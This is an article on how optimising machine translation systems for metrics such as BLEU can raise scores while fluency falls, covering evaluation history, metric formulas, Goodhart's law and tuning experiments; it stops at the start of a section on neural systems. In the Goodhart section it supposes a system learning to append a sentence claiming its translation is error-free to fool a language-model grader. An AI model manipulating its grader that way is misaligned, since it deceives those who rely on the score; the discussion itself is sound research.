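# Over-optimising machine translation for one accuracy metric, and the loss of fluency near the optimum

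## Metrics, fluency and Goodhart's law

Developers of machine translation systems cannot read everything that each new version produces, so they rely on automatic scores. Software computes such a score in seconds by comparing a translation with the source text, with a professional's translation of the same text (the reference), or with both. Developers also adjust a system to raise its score. At first, the output usually reads better as the score rises. If they push further, the score can keep rising while the output reads worse. This is over-optimisation, which means raising a metric past the point where the quality it stands for stops improving. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, treat it as a familiar observation about BLEU, the best known of the older scores.

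One of their examples shows how making a translation more accurate can make it less fluent. In the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett", the ending *-in* shows that the teacher is a woman. An English speaker would write "My teacher is nice", which leaves out the teacher's sex. "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but reads oddly, because English speakers mention a teacher's sex only when it matters. If a developer pushed a system hard to improve its score on a metric that penalised every lost piece of meaning, the system would at first stop dropping verbs and scrambling clauses, which readers would welcome. Near the top of the scale, only small losses like this one would remain, and the system would have to write "female teacher" every time to recover them.

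This example is limited because Flamich and colleagues know of no metric that explicitly checks such fine distinctions, and because a later "she" in a longer text would often supply the missing fact. The problem is harder to avoid in their other case, Japanese honorifics. Japanese marks the social relation between speakers in its word forms, and an English version that kept all of this information would need constant paraphrase.

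Accuracy is how fully a translation carries the meaning of the source; many papers call it adequacy, and some older ones fidelity. Fluency is how well formed and idiomatic a single translation reads in the target language. Naturalness is how closely a system's output as a whole resembles text originally written in the target language. Flamich and colleagues define it formally as a distance between two probability distributions. Ten thousand lines of English dialogue without a single contraction are not natural, even if each line is fluent and correct. Translationese is the collective name for traits like this, which distinguish translated text from text originally written in the language. Human translators produce it too, so even a professional reference translation can be a slightly skewed target.

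### Two scores, then one

Early evaluators rated meaning and readability separately. ALPAC's *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966), a study for a committee advising the US government, compared three human and three machine translations of a Russian book. Raters first judged how intelligible each English sentence was, without seeing the original. They then read the original, or a careful translation of it, and judged how much it added to what they had already understood. The more it added, the less faithful the translation. The study treated the two qualities as conceptually independent, but their average ratings were almost perfectly correlated. The two ratings gave different information for only a few sentences.

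That correlation is little evidence that the measures would agree on two good translations of the same sentence, which is where the teacher problem arises. On the nine-point intelligibility scale, raters who did not know Russian gave the human translations averages between 7.36 and 8.30 and the machine translations averages between 4.73 and 5.72. Almost any sensible measure of quality will agree with any other across a gap that wide.

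In the early 1990s the US defence research agency DARPA (then ARPA) based its evaluations on the same split. White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tried out scales for adequacy and fluency that people who didn't know the source language could use. Raters needed 11 minutes per passage for adequacy and four for fluency, compared with 26 for a panel of professional translators. *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) reports the full 1993 evaluation, in which eleven native English speakers rated the fluency of each sentence from one to five. They then took each fragment of an expert translation and rated, on the same scale, how much of its meaning the system's version contained, and a comprehension test followed.

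Here the more accurate system was the less fluent one. Translating from French into English without human help, IBM's experimental system Candide scored 0.580 for fluency on a scale from 0 to 1, while the commercial system SYSTRAN scored 0.540. For adequacy, SYSTRAN scored 0.743 and Candide 0.670. A single average would have put SYSTRAN ahead and hidden its lower fluency.

Later evaluations merged fluency and adequacy into one judgement, partly because raters scored them inconsistently. In the 2007 round of what is now the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose yearly shared tasks compare translation systems, agreement between raters was only 0.25 for fluency and 0.23 for adequacy, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ranking whole sentences from best to worst raised agreement to 0.37 and took less time. WMT switched to rankings, and some years later to direct assessment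 (DA), a single score from 0 to 100 for how well a translation conveys the meaning. Flamich and colleagues give two further reasons for the decline of separate scores: neither quality had a widely accepted formal definition, and systems optimised for accuracy alone were producing fluent text.

### Overlap metrics: BLEU and chrF

BLEU is based on the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human translation, called the reference. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) describes the calculation. For each length *n*, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram is credited at most as often as it occurs in the reference, a limit called clipping. If the reference contains "nice" once, clipping lowers the single-word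 precision of the candidate "nice nice nice nice" from 4/4 to 1/4.

Precision alone would still favour very short output, since the one-word candidate "nice" contains nothing wrong. BLEU therefore multiplies the precisions by a brevity penalty (BP), which depends on the candidate's length *c* and the reference's length *r*:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_N\right)^{1/N},\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\ge r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c<r\end{cases}$$

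The bracket with its exponent is a geometric mean, so one very low precision drags the whole score down.

If the reference is "my teacher is very nice" and the candidate is "my teacher is nice", we can calculate a score using only single words and word pairs. All four of the candidate's words occur in the reference, so $p_1 = 4/4$. Of its three word pairs, "my teacher" and "teacher is" occur in the reference but "is nice" does not, so $p_2 = 2/3$. The candidate has four words and the reference has five, so the penalty is $e^{1-5/4} = 0.78$. The geometric mean of 1 and 2/3 is 0.82, and multiplying it by the penalty gives a score of about 0.64.

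If the reference is instead "my female teacher is nice", the same candidate again matches four words out of four and two pairs out of three, and again scores 0.64. Omitting the teacher's sex lowers the score by the same amount as omitting the intensifier "very".

BLEU usually counts sequences of up to four words. The example would then score zero, because the candidate's only four-word sequence does not appear in the reference. In practice, the software adds up the counts over a whole test set before calculating the precisions, so zeros are rare.

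The choice of *N* affects how well BLEU tracks fluency. Papineni and colleagues checked BLEU against the adequacy and fluency scores from DARPA's 1994 evaluation, and found that short sequences tracked adequacy better while long ones tracked fluency better. Single words were the best guide to adequacy, but "nice is teacher my" contains all the right words and not one right pair. They also cautioned that a single number cannot be expected to follow both quantities unless the two are highly correlated, as they were in this data. BLEU's correlation with fluency for French into English was 0.9958, but this came from just six systems, one of them a human expert, so the worry about ALPAC's wide gap applies here too. Developers were soon raising their BLEU scores from week to week. By 2006 Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn were arguing in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research* that a higher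 BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

The metric chrF, which Maja Popović introduced in 2015, counts shared sequences of characters instead of words. It combines precision *P* (the share of the candidate's character sequences that occur in the reference) with recall *R* (the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the candidate), as $(1+\beta^2)PR/(\beta^2P+R)$. The common setting $\beta = 2$ treats recall as twice as important as precision, and the sequences usually run from one character to six. A word with the wrong ending can therefore receive partial credit. For example, if a system translating into German writes "Lehrer", a male teacher, where the reference has "Lehrerin", a female teacher, BLEU counts the word as a mismatch. On three-character sequences alone, chrF gives a precision of 4/4, a recall of 4/6 and a combined score of 0.71.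 Partial credit is useful in languages with many endings, but here it gives a high score to a translation with the wrong sex for the teacher.

### Neural metrics and quality estimation

A neural metric is a learned model that predicts human quality ratings. Common examples are COMET, BLEURT and MetricX. Developers start with a language model that already represents text as numbers, give it a candidate translation and a reference (COMET and recent versions of MetricX also take the source), and train it on scores that people gave to earlier translations. Such a model can recognise that "my instructor is kind" and "my teacher is nice" mean much the same, where BLEU counts only two matching words. Researchers moved to neural metrics because overlap metrics such as BLEU no longer agreed well with human ratings of modern systems. Neural scores are harder to explain, however. Anyone can work out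 by hand why BLEU gave a score of 0.64, but nobody can do this for COMET. Human ratings reflect style as well as meaning, so a neural metric mixes accuracy and fluency in proportions that nobody chose. Flamich and colleagues still class these models as accuracy metrics because they compare the candidate with a reference or a source.

Quality estimation, or QE, scores a candidate translation against the source alone, without a reference. It can therefore be used on text that no professional has translated, including text that a system is currently translating. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used QE to check the human references. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 look for errors, on a scale where 0 is a perfect translation and −1 corresponds to one minor error. The Russian and Hindi references scored lowest. The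 agency responsible for the Russian text improved it after seeing the scores. The Hindi agency insisted that its work was flawless, but some months later human raters put the Hindi reference only in the third group of translations. The check was useful, but it missed weaknesses in the Ukrainian reference. A QE score depends on the source, so it counts as an accuracy metric. Some other measures also need no reference, but they look only at the target text and bear on naturalness, such as the probability that a language model assigns to a sentence.

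### How people score translations now

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained annotators mark each error in a translation and give it a type, such as omission or grammar, and a severity. The score is the weighted sum of the errors. A common weighting gives one point for a minor error and five for a major one, with different weights for a few categories. An annotator might mark "My teacher is nice" for a minor omission and "My female teacher is nice" for minor awkwardness, and each would receive a one-point penalty. However, the error types are also recorded, so an analyst can later total errors of meaning and errors of style separately.

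In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a lighter method, annotators mark the stretches of text that contain errors and label each error minor or major, without sorting them into types. They then give the segment an overall score from 0 to 100. WMT adopted ESA in 2024 as a mix of direct assessment and MQM. Kocmi and colleagues report that it separated the systems into 37% more distinguishable groups than the previous method did, with half as many annotations. Its drawback for studying over-optimisation is that the overall score again combines accuracy and fluency, which are harder to separate afterwards without error types.

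### How a metric enters a system

A metric does limited harm when developers use it only to evaluate finished systems. Over-optimisation requires the score to influence the translations a system produces, and developers have allowed this in three ways.

The oldest way to optimise a translation system for a metric is to tune a few weights. A phrase-based system, the dominant kind in the 2000s, ranks possible translations by adding up perhaps a dozen weighted scores, such as how probable each phrase translation is and how probable the resulting English is. Developers search for the weights that give the highest metric score on a small set of sentences. Having so few weights to adjust limits how far tuning can exploit a quirk of the metric.

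Training all the parameters of a neural system leaves far more room for over-optimisation. The system produces a translation, the metric scores it, and the training procedure adjusts millions or billions of parameters to make high-scoring translations more probable. After enough rounds, the system can write in ways it never did before.

The last method leaves the system unchanged, has it generate, say, a hundred translations of a sentence, and keeps the one with the best score. QE can score each candidate directly. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the other candidates in place of the missing reference and keeps the candidate that scores best against them on average. The pressure on the metric grows with the number of candidates, even though the unchanged system produced all of them.

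A metric is no longer a reliable measure of translation quality once a system has been optimised for it, so careful researchers also report a held-out metric, which they did not use to build the system or select its output. This helps less when both metrics were trained on the same human ratings, because they may then make the same mistakes.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives the popular version as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This version is too broad for a translation researcher to use to work out what went wrong or how to fix it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into separate mechanisms,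 three of which apply directly to translation.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. Write the metric as $M = G + \varepsilon$, the true quality plus an error. Whoever selects for a high *M* selects partly for high quality and partly for lucky error. Among a hundred decent translations of one sentence, the BLEU winner is to some extent the one that happened to use "nice" where the reference translator also happened to write "nice", and "kind" would have been just as good. If quality and error both follow normal distributions, the expected quality of a translation that scores *m* above average is

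$$E[G \mid M=m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,m,$$

measured from the average quality, where the two $\sigma^2$ are the variances of quality and error. With equal variances, half of any apparent gain is luck. Picking the best of a hundred candidates with a perfect metric would buy about 2.5 standard deviations of quality, and with this noisy one about 1.8.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can escape this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because one can "just use Bayes", which means discounting the score by the right factor. Both are right, because the discount corrects the estimate of quality but doesn't change which candidate ranks first if every candidate's score is equally noisy.

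In this model, quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly, so regressional Goodhart with well-behaved errors can explain diminishing returns but not output that gets worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that in the same simple model, *M* and *G* are negatively correlated among the very highest scores if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of quality. Huge errors are then rare, but less rare than huge differences in quality. A metric that overrates one translation in ten thousand by an enormous margin may do no harm when a developer compares five systems, but a lot of harm when software searches through a million candidates.

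Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with aims of its own. WMT's organisers want to know which system translates best, while a team that enters wants, among other things, to come first. Without cheating, a team that knows which metric will produce the automatic ranking can select its output by that metric, and a high rank is then weaker evidence of translation quality. The other party could also be the translation system itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against a learned score, reserves the term for a model that actively manipulates the score, and did not expect to see this in its own experiments because its models were too weak. In translation, a system graded by a language model might learn to append a sentence declaring the translation free of errors.

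The remaining variant is extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relation between metric and quality no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen, and the difference matters for translation. The metric may be an approximation that was only accurate in the region where people collected data. A neural metric learns from ratings of ordinary system output. If nobody rated translations that repeat their last clause or drift into a third language, training did not constrain the metric's score for such text, and the score may be high. The remedy is a better metric, trained on more examples and more unusual ones.

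Alternatively, the metric may be faultless, and the relation between accuracy and naturalness may change near the optimum. Far from the best attainable translations, the two improve together, since a system that stops garbling its sentences gains on both. Flamich and colleagues argue that more of one has to mean less of the other close to the frontier, which is the set of best attainable pairs of accuracy and naturalness. Optimising even a perfect measure of accuracy would then lead a system from "my teacher" to the less natural "my female teacher".

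## 2002–2016: phrase-based systems tuned to BLEU

A developer who tuned a phrase-based translation system to BLEU typically had about fifteen numbers to adjust. These were enough to improve the output but usually too few to do it much harm. Serious damage appeared when researchers removed this limit and let software change a translation in any way that raised its score.

### How tuning sets the weights

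A phrase-based system relies on a large table of short word sequences and their possible translations, which software extracts from texts that exist in both languages. The decoder, the program that does the translating, cuts a source sentence into pieces, looks up each piece in the table and puts the results in some order. Even a short sentence allows a huge number of combinations. To choose among them, the decoder gives each candidate translation *e* of the source sentence *f* a score:

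$$\text{score}(e,f)=\lambda_1h_1(e,f)+\lambda_2h_2(e,f)+\dots+\lambda_Mh_M(e,f)$$

Each $h_m$ is a feature, a number that captures one thing about the candidate, and $\lambda_m$ is its weight. *Discriminative Training and Maximum Entropy Models for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och and Ney, 2002) presented this framework, which made systems easy to extend because any new source of knowledge about translation could be added as a feature. Typical features are the probability of the phrase translations, the probability that a language model assigns to the English, a word count and a penalty for reordering. *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* (Cer, Manning and Jurafsky, 2010) used 14 features for Chinese into English and 16 for Arabic into English.

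Suppose a system has only two features and is choosing between three translations of "Meine Lehrerin ist nett":

| Candidate | Phrase translation feature | Language model feature |
|---|---|---|
| my female teacher is nice | −1 | −12 |
| my teacher is nice | −3 | −8 |
| teacher nice | −9 | −5 |

Both features are logarithms of probabilities, so a number closer to zero is better. With a weight of 1 on the first feature and γ on the language model, the three scores are −1 − 12γ, −3 − 8γ and −9 − 5γ. When γ is below 0.5, the system writes "my female teacher is nice". Between 0.5 and 2, it writes "my teacher is nice". Above 2, it writes "teacher nice", because a language model multiplies in another probability for every word, which tends to favour short strings.

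Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed choosing the weights that give the best metric score on a development set, a small collection of sentences with reference translations, held out from the training texts. Minimum error rate training (MERT) became the standard method.

MERT begins with a list of the decoder's best candidates for each sentence in the development set. It can't find better weights by following a gradient, because BLEU depends only on which candidate ranks first. A small change in the weights usually leaves BLEU unchanged, but BLEU jumps when one candidate overtakes another. Each candidate's model score is a straight line in γ, so a new candidate can only take the lead where two lines cross, which in the example happens at 0.5 and 2. The software tries one value of γ in each interval, adds up the winning candidates' matching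 word sequences over the development set, and keeps the interval with the highest BLEU. If the reference is "my teacher is nice", any γ between 0.5 and 2 works equally well.

With 14 weights instead of one, the software runs this search along many directions. The decoder then produces new lists with the new weights, and the process repeats until the weights settle. This search can stop at a minor peak, so Cer and colleagues restarted it from 20 random points in every round. Tuning their Chinese system to BLEU took ten rounds and about 24 hours, not counting the decoder's running time.

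Och tuned a Chinese–English system to several criteria in turn, among them BLEU and two kinds of word error rate. On new text, the system tuned to a given criterion usually scored best by that criterion. Gains on the development set therefore carried over to other sentences, but because he measured them with the same family of metrics, the experiment did not show whether readers preferred the result. He assumed that better metrics would "lead directly to improved machine translation quality", and Cer and colleagues quoted the remark seven years later because they doubted it.

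### Why the output became more fluent at first

A system that produces the right words in the wrong order matches few of the longer word sequences that BLEU counts, so its score is low. MERT can raise its score by giving more weight to the features that affect local word order, such as the language model. The phrase table also contributes, because a phrase-based system can learn small changes of order as part of a phrase, as *The Alignment Template Approach to Statistical Machine Translation* (Och and Ney, 2004) describes. If the table pairs the French "voiture rouge" with "red car", the decoder puts the adjective in the right place without needing a rule about adjectives.

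Cer and colleagues' Chinese system did worse when they tuned it to a version of BLEU that counts only single words. It scored 29.6 on ordinary four-word BLEU (researchers usually multiply the score by 100), compared with 32.5 when tuned to sequences of up to three words and 31.8 when tuned to sequences of up to four. For Arabic, the gap between single-word and four-word tuning was only about one point. A system tuned on single words still has a language model, which prevents the worst scrambling of word order.

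Human ratings provide some indirect evidence too. In 2005 the US standards institute NIST had people rate the adequacy and fluency of Arabic–English translation systems. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared these ratings with BLEU for six fully automatic entries. All six were phrase-based and trained on the same parallel texts, and most of the teams had tuned to BLEU with MERT. BLEU accounted for 74% of the variation in fluency and 87% of the variation in adequacy. Six is a very small sample, but among these similar systems, the ones with higher BLEU tended to read better.

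However, BLEU counts no word sequences longer than four words, so it cannot detect when a sentence consists of well-formed pieces that do not belong together. German often puts the verb at the end of a long clause, so a translator into English may have to move it by ten or fifteen words. If the decoder leaves the verb at the end, the error affects only the few word sequences around it.

### Tuning to better metrics

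By 2010 researchers had several metrics that agreed with human judges better than BLEU did. TER counts the word insertions, deletions and replacements, and the moves of blocks of words, needed to turn the candidate into a reference. TERp adds synonyms and paraphrases. METEOR matches single words, accepts synonyms and different forms of the same word, and lowers the score if the matching words are scattered in the candidate. If better metrics led directly to better translations, tuning to one of these should have produced output that people preferred.

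Cer and colleagues tested this by tuning the same Chinese system to fourteen metrics or metric variants, and an Arabic system to nearly as many. They then hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to compare pairs of outputs for 200 sentences. Three workers saw each pair alongside a human reference and chose the translation that was easier to read and better conveyed what the reference said.

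For Chinese, people preferred the system tuned to BLEU over the one tuned to TERp in 57.5% of cases. For Arabic, they preferred the BLEU-tuned system in 62% of cases over one tuned to a version of METEOR that its designers had adjusted to match human rankings. For Chinese, they preferred the system tuned to that version of METEOR over the TERp-tuned one in 60% of cases. These were the only three statistically significant differences among the study's 25 comparisons. In most of the others, people could hardly tell the systems apart.

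The result for TERp may be partly bad luck. When the researchers repeated the tuning five times from different random starting points, the BLEU scores of the systems tuned to TERp had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 0.3 for systems tuned to BLEU. A single system tuned to TERp could therefore be unrepresentative, but that instability is itself a drawback for a developer who will tune only once.

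A metric could agree well with human judges and still be a poor one to optimise. Researchers measured agreement by comparing finished systems, whereas tuning searches among thousands of sets of weights and can find weaknesses that few finished systems show. Some metrics also make the search harder than others do. Cer and colleagues saw ordinary overfitting as well. Tuning the Chinese system to five-word BLEU produced more four-word matches on the development set than tuning to four-word BLEU did, but the advantage disappeared on the test set. This is a small example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law, since part of the gain on the development set was luck.

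WMT's organisers tried a similar comparison in 2011. They gave every team the same Urdu–English system, the same tuning software and a development set with four reference translations per sentence, and asked each team to tune the system to its own metric. People then compared the tuned systems' translations of 883 new sentences. That year nearly all the competing metrics had agreed with human rankings better than BLEU did when scoring other people's systems, but tuning to them brought no clear gain. The system tuned to BLEU won or tied 79% of its comparisons, and most of the others won or tied between 68% and 77%.

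Ties make up much of those figures. Judges called two systems equal in 38% of comparisons. The BLEU system won 28% outright, and its serious rivals won 26% to 29%. If only outright wins count, the system tuned to a metric called TESLA-F moves from near the bottom of the table to near the top. The organisers suspected that the Urdu output was too poor for judges to reliably tell one bad translation from another. This seems plausible, because TESLA's designers repeated the experiment on three European language pairs and their judges did notice a difference between tuning to TESLA and tuning to BLEU. WMT held further tuning tasks in 2015 and 2016, and *Results of the WMT15 Tuning Shared Task* (Stanojević, Kamran and Bojar, 2015) reports the 2015 task.

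The small differences suggest that tuning had limited room to over-optimise. All the candidates came from one phrase table, and the same language model helped to rank them, whichever metric the developers tuned to. With a dozen or so weights, MERT could make translations more literal or smoother, longer or shorter, but it could not build a new kind of sentence just to score well on the metric.

### When the length goes wrong

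Length was the exception, because a single weight can control it. Only the brevity penalty prevents a system tuned to BLEU from leaving out words with uncertain translations. Without the penalty, as Cer and colleagues point out, tuning would probably produce "pathologically short translations". METEOR's usual settings instead favour long output, because they give much more weight to covering the reference than to avoiding extra words. In WMT's 2011 task, a system tuned to a metric called ROSE produced overlong and faulty sentences and won or tied only 5% of its comparisons, though the organisers thought a software error might be responsible.

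The brevity penalty can also be exploited, because it depends on the total length of the test set. *Climbing Mount BLEU* (Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann, 2016) cites an example that David Chiang and colleagues described in 2008. A system that translates news well and web forums badly can raise its BLEU score by writing long translations of the news, where most of its words will match, and short ones of the forum posts, where few would. The total length is right, but readers of the forum posts get less than they would from a separate system tuned for that kind of text.

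Preslav Nakov and colleagues found a less obvious cause of short output in 2012. They were tuning with pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO), which compares two candidate translations of a sentence and adjusts the weights so that the one with the higher score ranks first. PRO needs a score for each sentence, but ordinary BLEU is zero for any sentence without a four-word match. The usual fix, BLEU+1, adds one to both the number of matching word sequences and the total number of sequences, for every length above one word.

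That repair favours short candidates. If neither of two candidates has a four-word match, one with eight words, and so five four-word sequences, gets a four-word precision of 1/6, while one with twelve words and nine sequences gets 1/10. The brevity penalty is unchanged, so it does not offset the shorter candidate's advantage. Nakov and colleagues traced part of the problem to this and part to scoring sentences one at a time. When they let PRO use BLEU over the whole development set, the output had the right length.

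A year later, while tuning on long sentences, the same group found candidates they named monsters, which were extremely long translations with hardly any matching sequences. PRO learns from pairs with very different scores, so it kept using the monsters as examples of what to avoid. The resulting weights could lower BLEU on new text by several points. The problem was how PRO selected its examples, not BLEU, which correctly gave the monsters low scores. The researchers could fix it by excluding candidates that were too long or scored too badly.

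All of these failures are easy to detect by comparing the length of the output with that of the reference. Bad word order is harder to detect with BLEU.

### Many word orders, one score

Callison-Burch and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that a typical translation has an enormous number of rearrangements with the same BLEU score. Suppose the reference is "my teacher is very nice to new students" and a system writes "my teacher is nice towards new students". Three of the candidate's word pairs occur in the reference: "my teacher", "teacher is" and "new students". Between the other words there is no matching pair, and we can mark these places with a bar:

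my teacher is | nice | towards | new students

Cutting the sentence at the bars and shuffling the four pieces cannot lower its BLEU score, because each match lies inside a piece and the number of words stays the same. One possible result is "new students nice towards my teacher is", which is ungrammatical and, if anything, suggests that the students are nice to the teacher.

In general, a candidate with *k* words and *b* matching word pairs has *k* − *b* pieces, and there are

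$$(k-b)!$$

ways to arrange them. Here *k* is 7 and *b* is 3, so there are 4! = 24 arrangements, including the original. One of the real examples in the paper comes from the 2005 NIST evaluation and describes a prisoner boarding a plane to Miami. It has 18 words and punctuation marks and 10 matching pairs, which gives 8! = 40,320 arrangements, among them one that begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm". For some sentences from the system with the second-best BLEU score in that evaluation, the number of arrangements exceeded 10^73.

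Words that match no reference can also be changed without lowering the BLEU score. In the Miami sentence, "when" and "taken" appear in no reference, so "black" and "helicopters" could replace them. With several references, a candidate translation can combine matching pieces from different ones and end up repeating the same meaning.

A phrase-based system would not necessarily write any of these sentences. Its language model gives "towards my teacher is" a very low probability, and MERT would not normally turn that feature off, because the language model generally improves BLEU. But BLEU alone does not determine whether a sentence is readable, so readability has to come from something else in the system.

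The number of arrangements with the same BLEU score also shrinks as a translation approaches the reference. A perfect copy of an eight-word reference has seven matching word pairs and forms a single piece, so only one order is possible. BLEU therefore constrains word order least in mediocre translations and quite tightly in near-perfect ones. Pushing the score high enough might force the words into the right order, if a system can get close to a perfect score.

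Callison-Burch and colleagues supported their argument with two cases in which BLEU disagreed with human judges. The first was a seventh entry in the NIST evaluation, which the judges ranked first and BLEU ranked sixth. In one sentence, the reference said that an Iranian minister, Kharazi, "would boycott" a conference. The seventh entry used "will not attend", and judges gave it fours and fives out of five for adequacy and fluency. The system that BLEU ranked second matched more single words and word pairs but did not convey the boycott, and judges gave it twos and threes. BLEU accounted for 74% of the variation in fluency among the other six entries, but only 0.2% when the seventh was included.

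That entry was not fully automatic. English speakers who did not know Arabic had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and then edited the result, and Callison-Burch himself had written the description of the system. The case is a reason for caution when comparing very different kinds of translation, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a developer tunes an ordinary system.

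For the second case, the researchers compared a rule-based system, SYSTRAN, with two phrase-based ones on debates from the European Parliament. They trained one phrase-based system on the full collection of 14 to 15 million words per language and the other on a sixty-fourth of it, an amount chosen to give a BLEU score just above SYSTRAN's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences for fluency and adequacy. Their ratings showed that SYSTRAN's BLEU score greatly understated its quality. A system that learns its phrases from parliamentary debates will often produce the same wording as a reference translation from those debates, while a rule-based system may express the same thing correctly in other words.

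Despite both cases, the researchers listed tuning feature weights as an appropriate use of BLEU, at least until somebody proposed a better metric. They objected mainly to using BLEU to compare systems of different kinds.

### Climbing Mount BLEU

Ten years later, Smith and colleagues examined what the translations with the highest BLEU scores look like. They used their program Docent, a phrase-based decoder that holds the translation of a whole document in memory and changes it bit by bit. It picks a random spot and tries a change there, such as translating a phrase differently, swapping two phrases or dividing the source into different phrases. Docent normally accepts a change if it improves the weighted sum of the features that keep the translation readable. In this experiment, the researchers set all the usual weights to zero and had it accept a change only if it raised the document's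 BLEU score against the reference.

They trained a German–English system on about 1.5 million sentences from the European Parliament and tested it on 52 news documents containing 3,052 sentences. They started from the output of Moses, a standard phrase-based decoder whose weights they had tuned with MERT in the usual way. After $2^{25}$ (roughly 33 million) proposed changes, average BLEU had risen from 19.3 to 50.4. Researchers at the time would have expected a 31-point gain to greatly improve the translations.

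Smith and colleagues compared the two versions of the first 100 sentences themselves, in random order and without knowing which was which. They judged the Moses version better in 59 cases and the high-BLEU version better in 23, with 18 ties. Sentences that got worse often got much worse, while most improvements were slight. The blinding may not have been perfect, since strings of nonsense are easy to recognise, but this seems unlikely to change the conclusion.

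The reference translation of one of the German sentences is "in this sense, the measures will partially undermine the american democratic system". Moses produced "in this sense, undermine these measures in the democratic system of the united states". The word order is wrong, but a patient reader can work out the meaning. The high-BLEU version is "the democratic system in this sense, the measures partially undermine the american". It shares longer runs of words with the reference but makes no sense, because "the american" has no noun after it. Moses had translated that part correctly as "the democratic system of the united states", but those words matched less of the reference.

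The new version of a sentence about asking a doctor whether to go ahead with something reads even worse. It begins "the important thing is to have a doctor performed but, with to take it", yet it has eight four-word matches with the reference. The Moses version is clumsy but understandable, and has none.

In a third example the result is readable. The source says that something is also a risk factor for several other types of cancer. The human translator wrote "others" and left out "cancer", presumably because the context made it clear. Moses had kept the word. The optimised version copied the reference exactly and then added "cancers" after the full stop, apparently because Docent has to translate every source word and putting it there broke up the fewest matches. The metric thus penalised the Moses translation for including a word that the reference left out.

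These examples illustrate the permutation argument. The optimised sentences consist of long pieces of the reference with the leftover words placed in the gaps, and reordering the pieces changes the score little.

Smith and colleagues tested in two ways whether Docent had got stuck and a better search would have found the reference itself, a good translation with a BLEU score of 100. First, they restarted the search from random translations, whose average score was only 3.6. The results reached almost exactly the same score as before and contained many of the same fragments. Second, they replaced the real reference with random gibberish that Docent had built from its own phrase table, so the program could certainly produce it.

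| Starting translation | Reference | Average BLEU before | Average BLEU after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moses output | human translation | 19.3 | 50.4 | 25.9–72.5 |
| random | human translation | 3.6 | 50.2 | 24.9–71.5 |
| random | another random translation | 6.8 | 98.4 | 96.8–99.6 |

The search could evidently come very close to a reference when the necessary phrases were available. Random translations are easier to reach because they keep the source order, so the researchers also used Moses output as the target, and again got scores in the high 90s. The phrase table was therefore the obstacle to matching a human reference. Human translators choose words that the table does not list as translations of the German ones, or they restructure the sentence, and then no combination of phrases can reproduce what they wrote. Scores of about 50 were probably close to the maximum for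 this system. It could not reach the top scores, which would have required a sensible word order.

Docent's usual weighted sum played no part in the search, but it includes a language model and so is sensitive to fluency. When the search started from Moses output, this sum fell as BLEU rose. Some fall was likely, since Moses had already searched for translations that maximise the sum. When the search started from random translations, the sum first rose a little along with BLEU, then gradually declined while BLEU kept rising. It still finished above its starting point, so translations that matched scraps of a reference scored better than random ones. This rise and decline is the pattern of over-optimisation, although the evidence for it here is another imperfect score and not a human judgement.

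The study supports explaining that pattern by errors in the metric rather than by a real conflict between accuracy and naturalness. Most of the optimised sentences lost meaning as well as fluency, so they did not become unnatural by conveying the German too precisely. They are a clear case of extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leaves the region where people had checked the metric. Papineni and colleagues had found that BLEU tracked quality across translations that ranged from worse to better, but quality did not follow when Smith and colleagues changed BLEU directly. Smith and colleagues added that BLEU can still be a good measure of translations that were not produced by optimising it.

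The experiment gave the software the reference translation of the text it was translating, which no working translation system has. MERT uses references only for the development set, and it must find one set of weights that works for all those sentences and then for new ones. It cannot move "cancers" after a full stop in one sentence just because that helps there. Smith and colleagues thought the usual features made it unlikely that a tuned system would produce such translations, but they warned that blindly optimising the weights for BLEU could bring it dangerously close to doing so. They suggested keeping the usual features and using BLEU to choose only among translations that already score well on them.

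The human comparison also covers only the translations with the lowest and highest BLEU scores, 19.3 and 50.4. Nobody judged the translations in between, so quality may have fallen from the start or improved over the first few BLEU points before falling.

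## 2016–2021: neural systems trained on BLEU

Neural translation systems replaced phrase-based ones from about 2016. Training all their parameters on BLEU could do far more damage than tuning the few weights of a phrase-based system. But researchers who started with good systems usually gained only a little BLEU, and human raters found no improvement in the one large comparison.

### Why researchers wanted a whole-sentence score

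A neural system writes a translation one word at a time. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, based on the source sentence and the words it has already written. Ordinary training, known as maximum likelihood, adjusts the parameters to make each word of the reference more probable after the words before it. If the reference is "my teacher is nice", training raises the probability of "nice" after "my teacher is".

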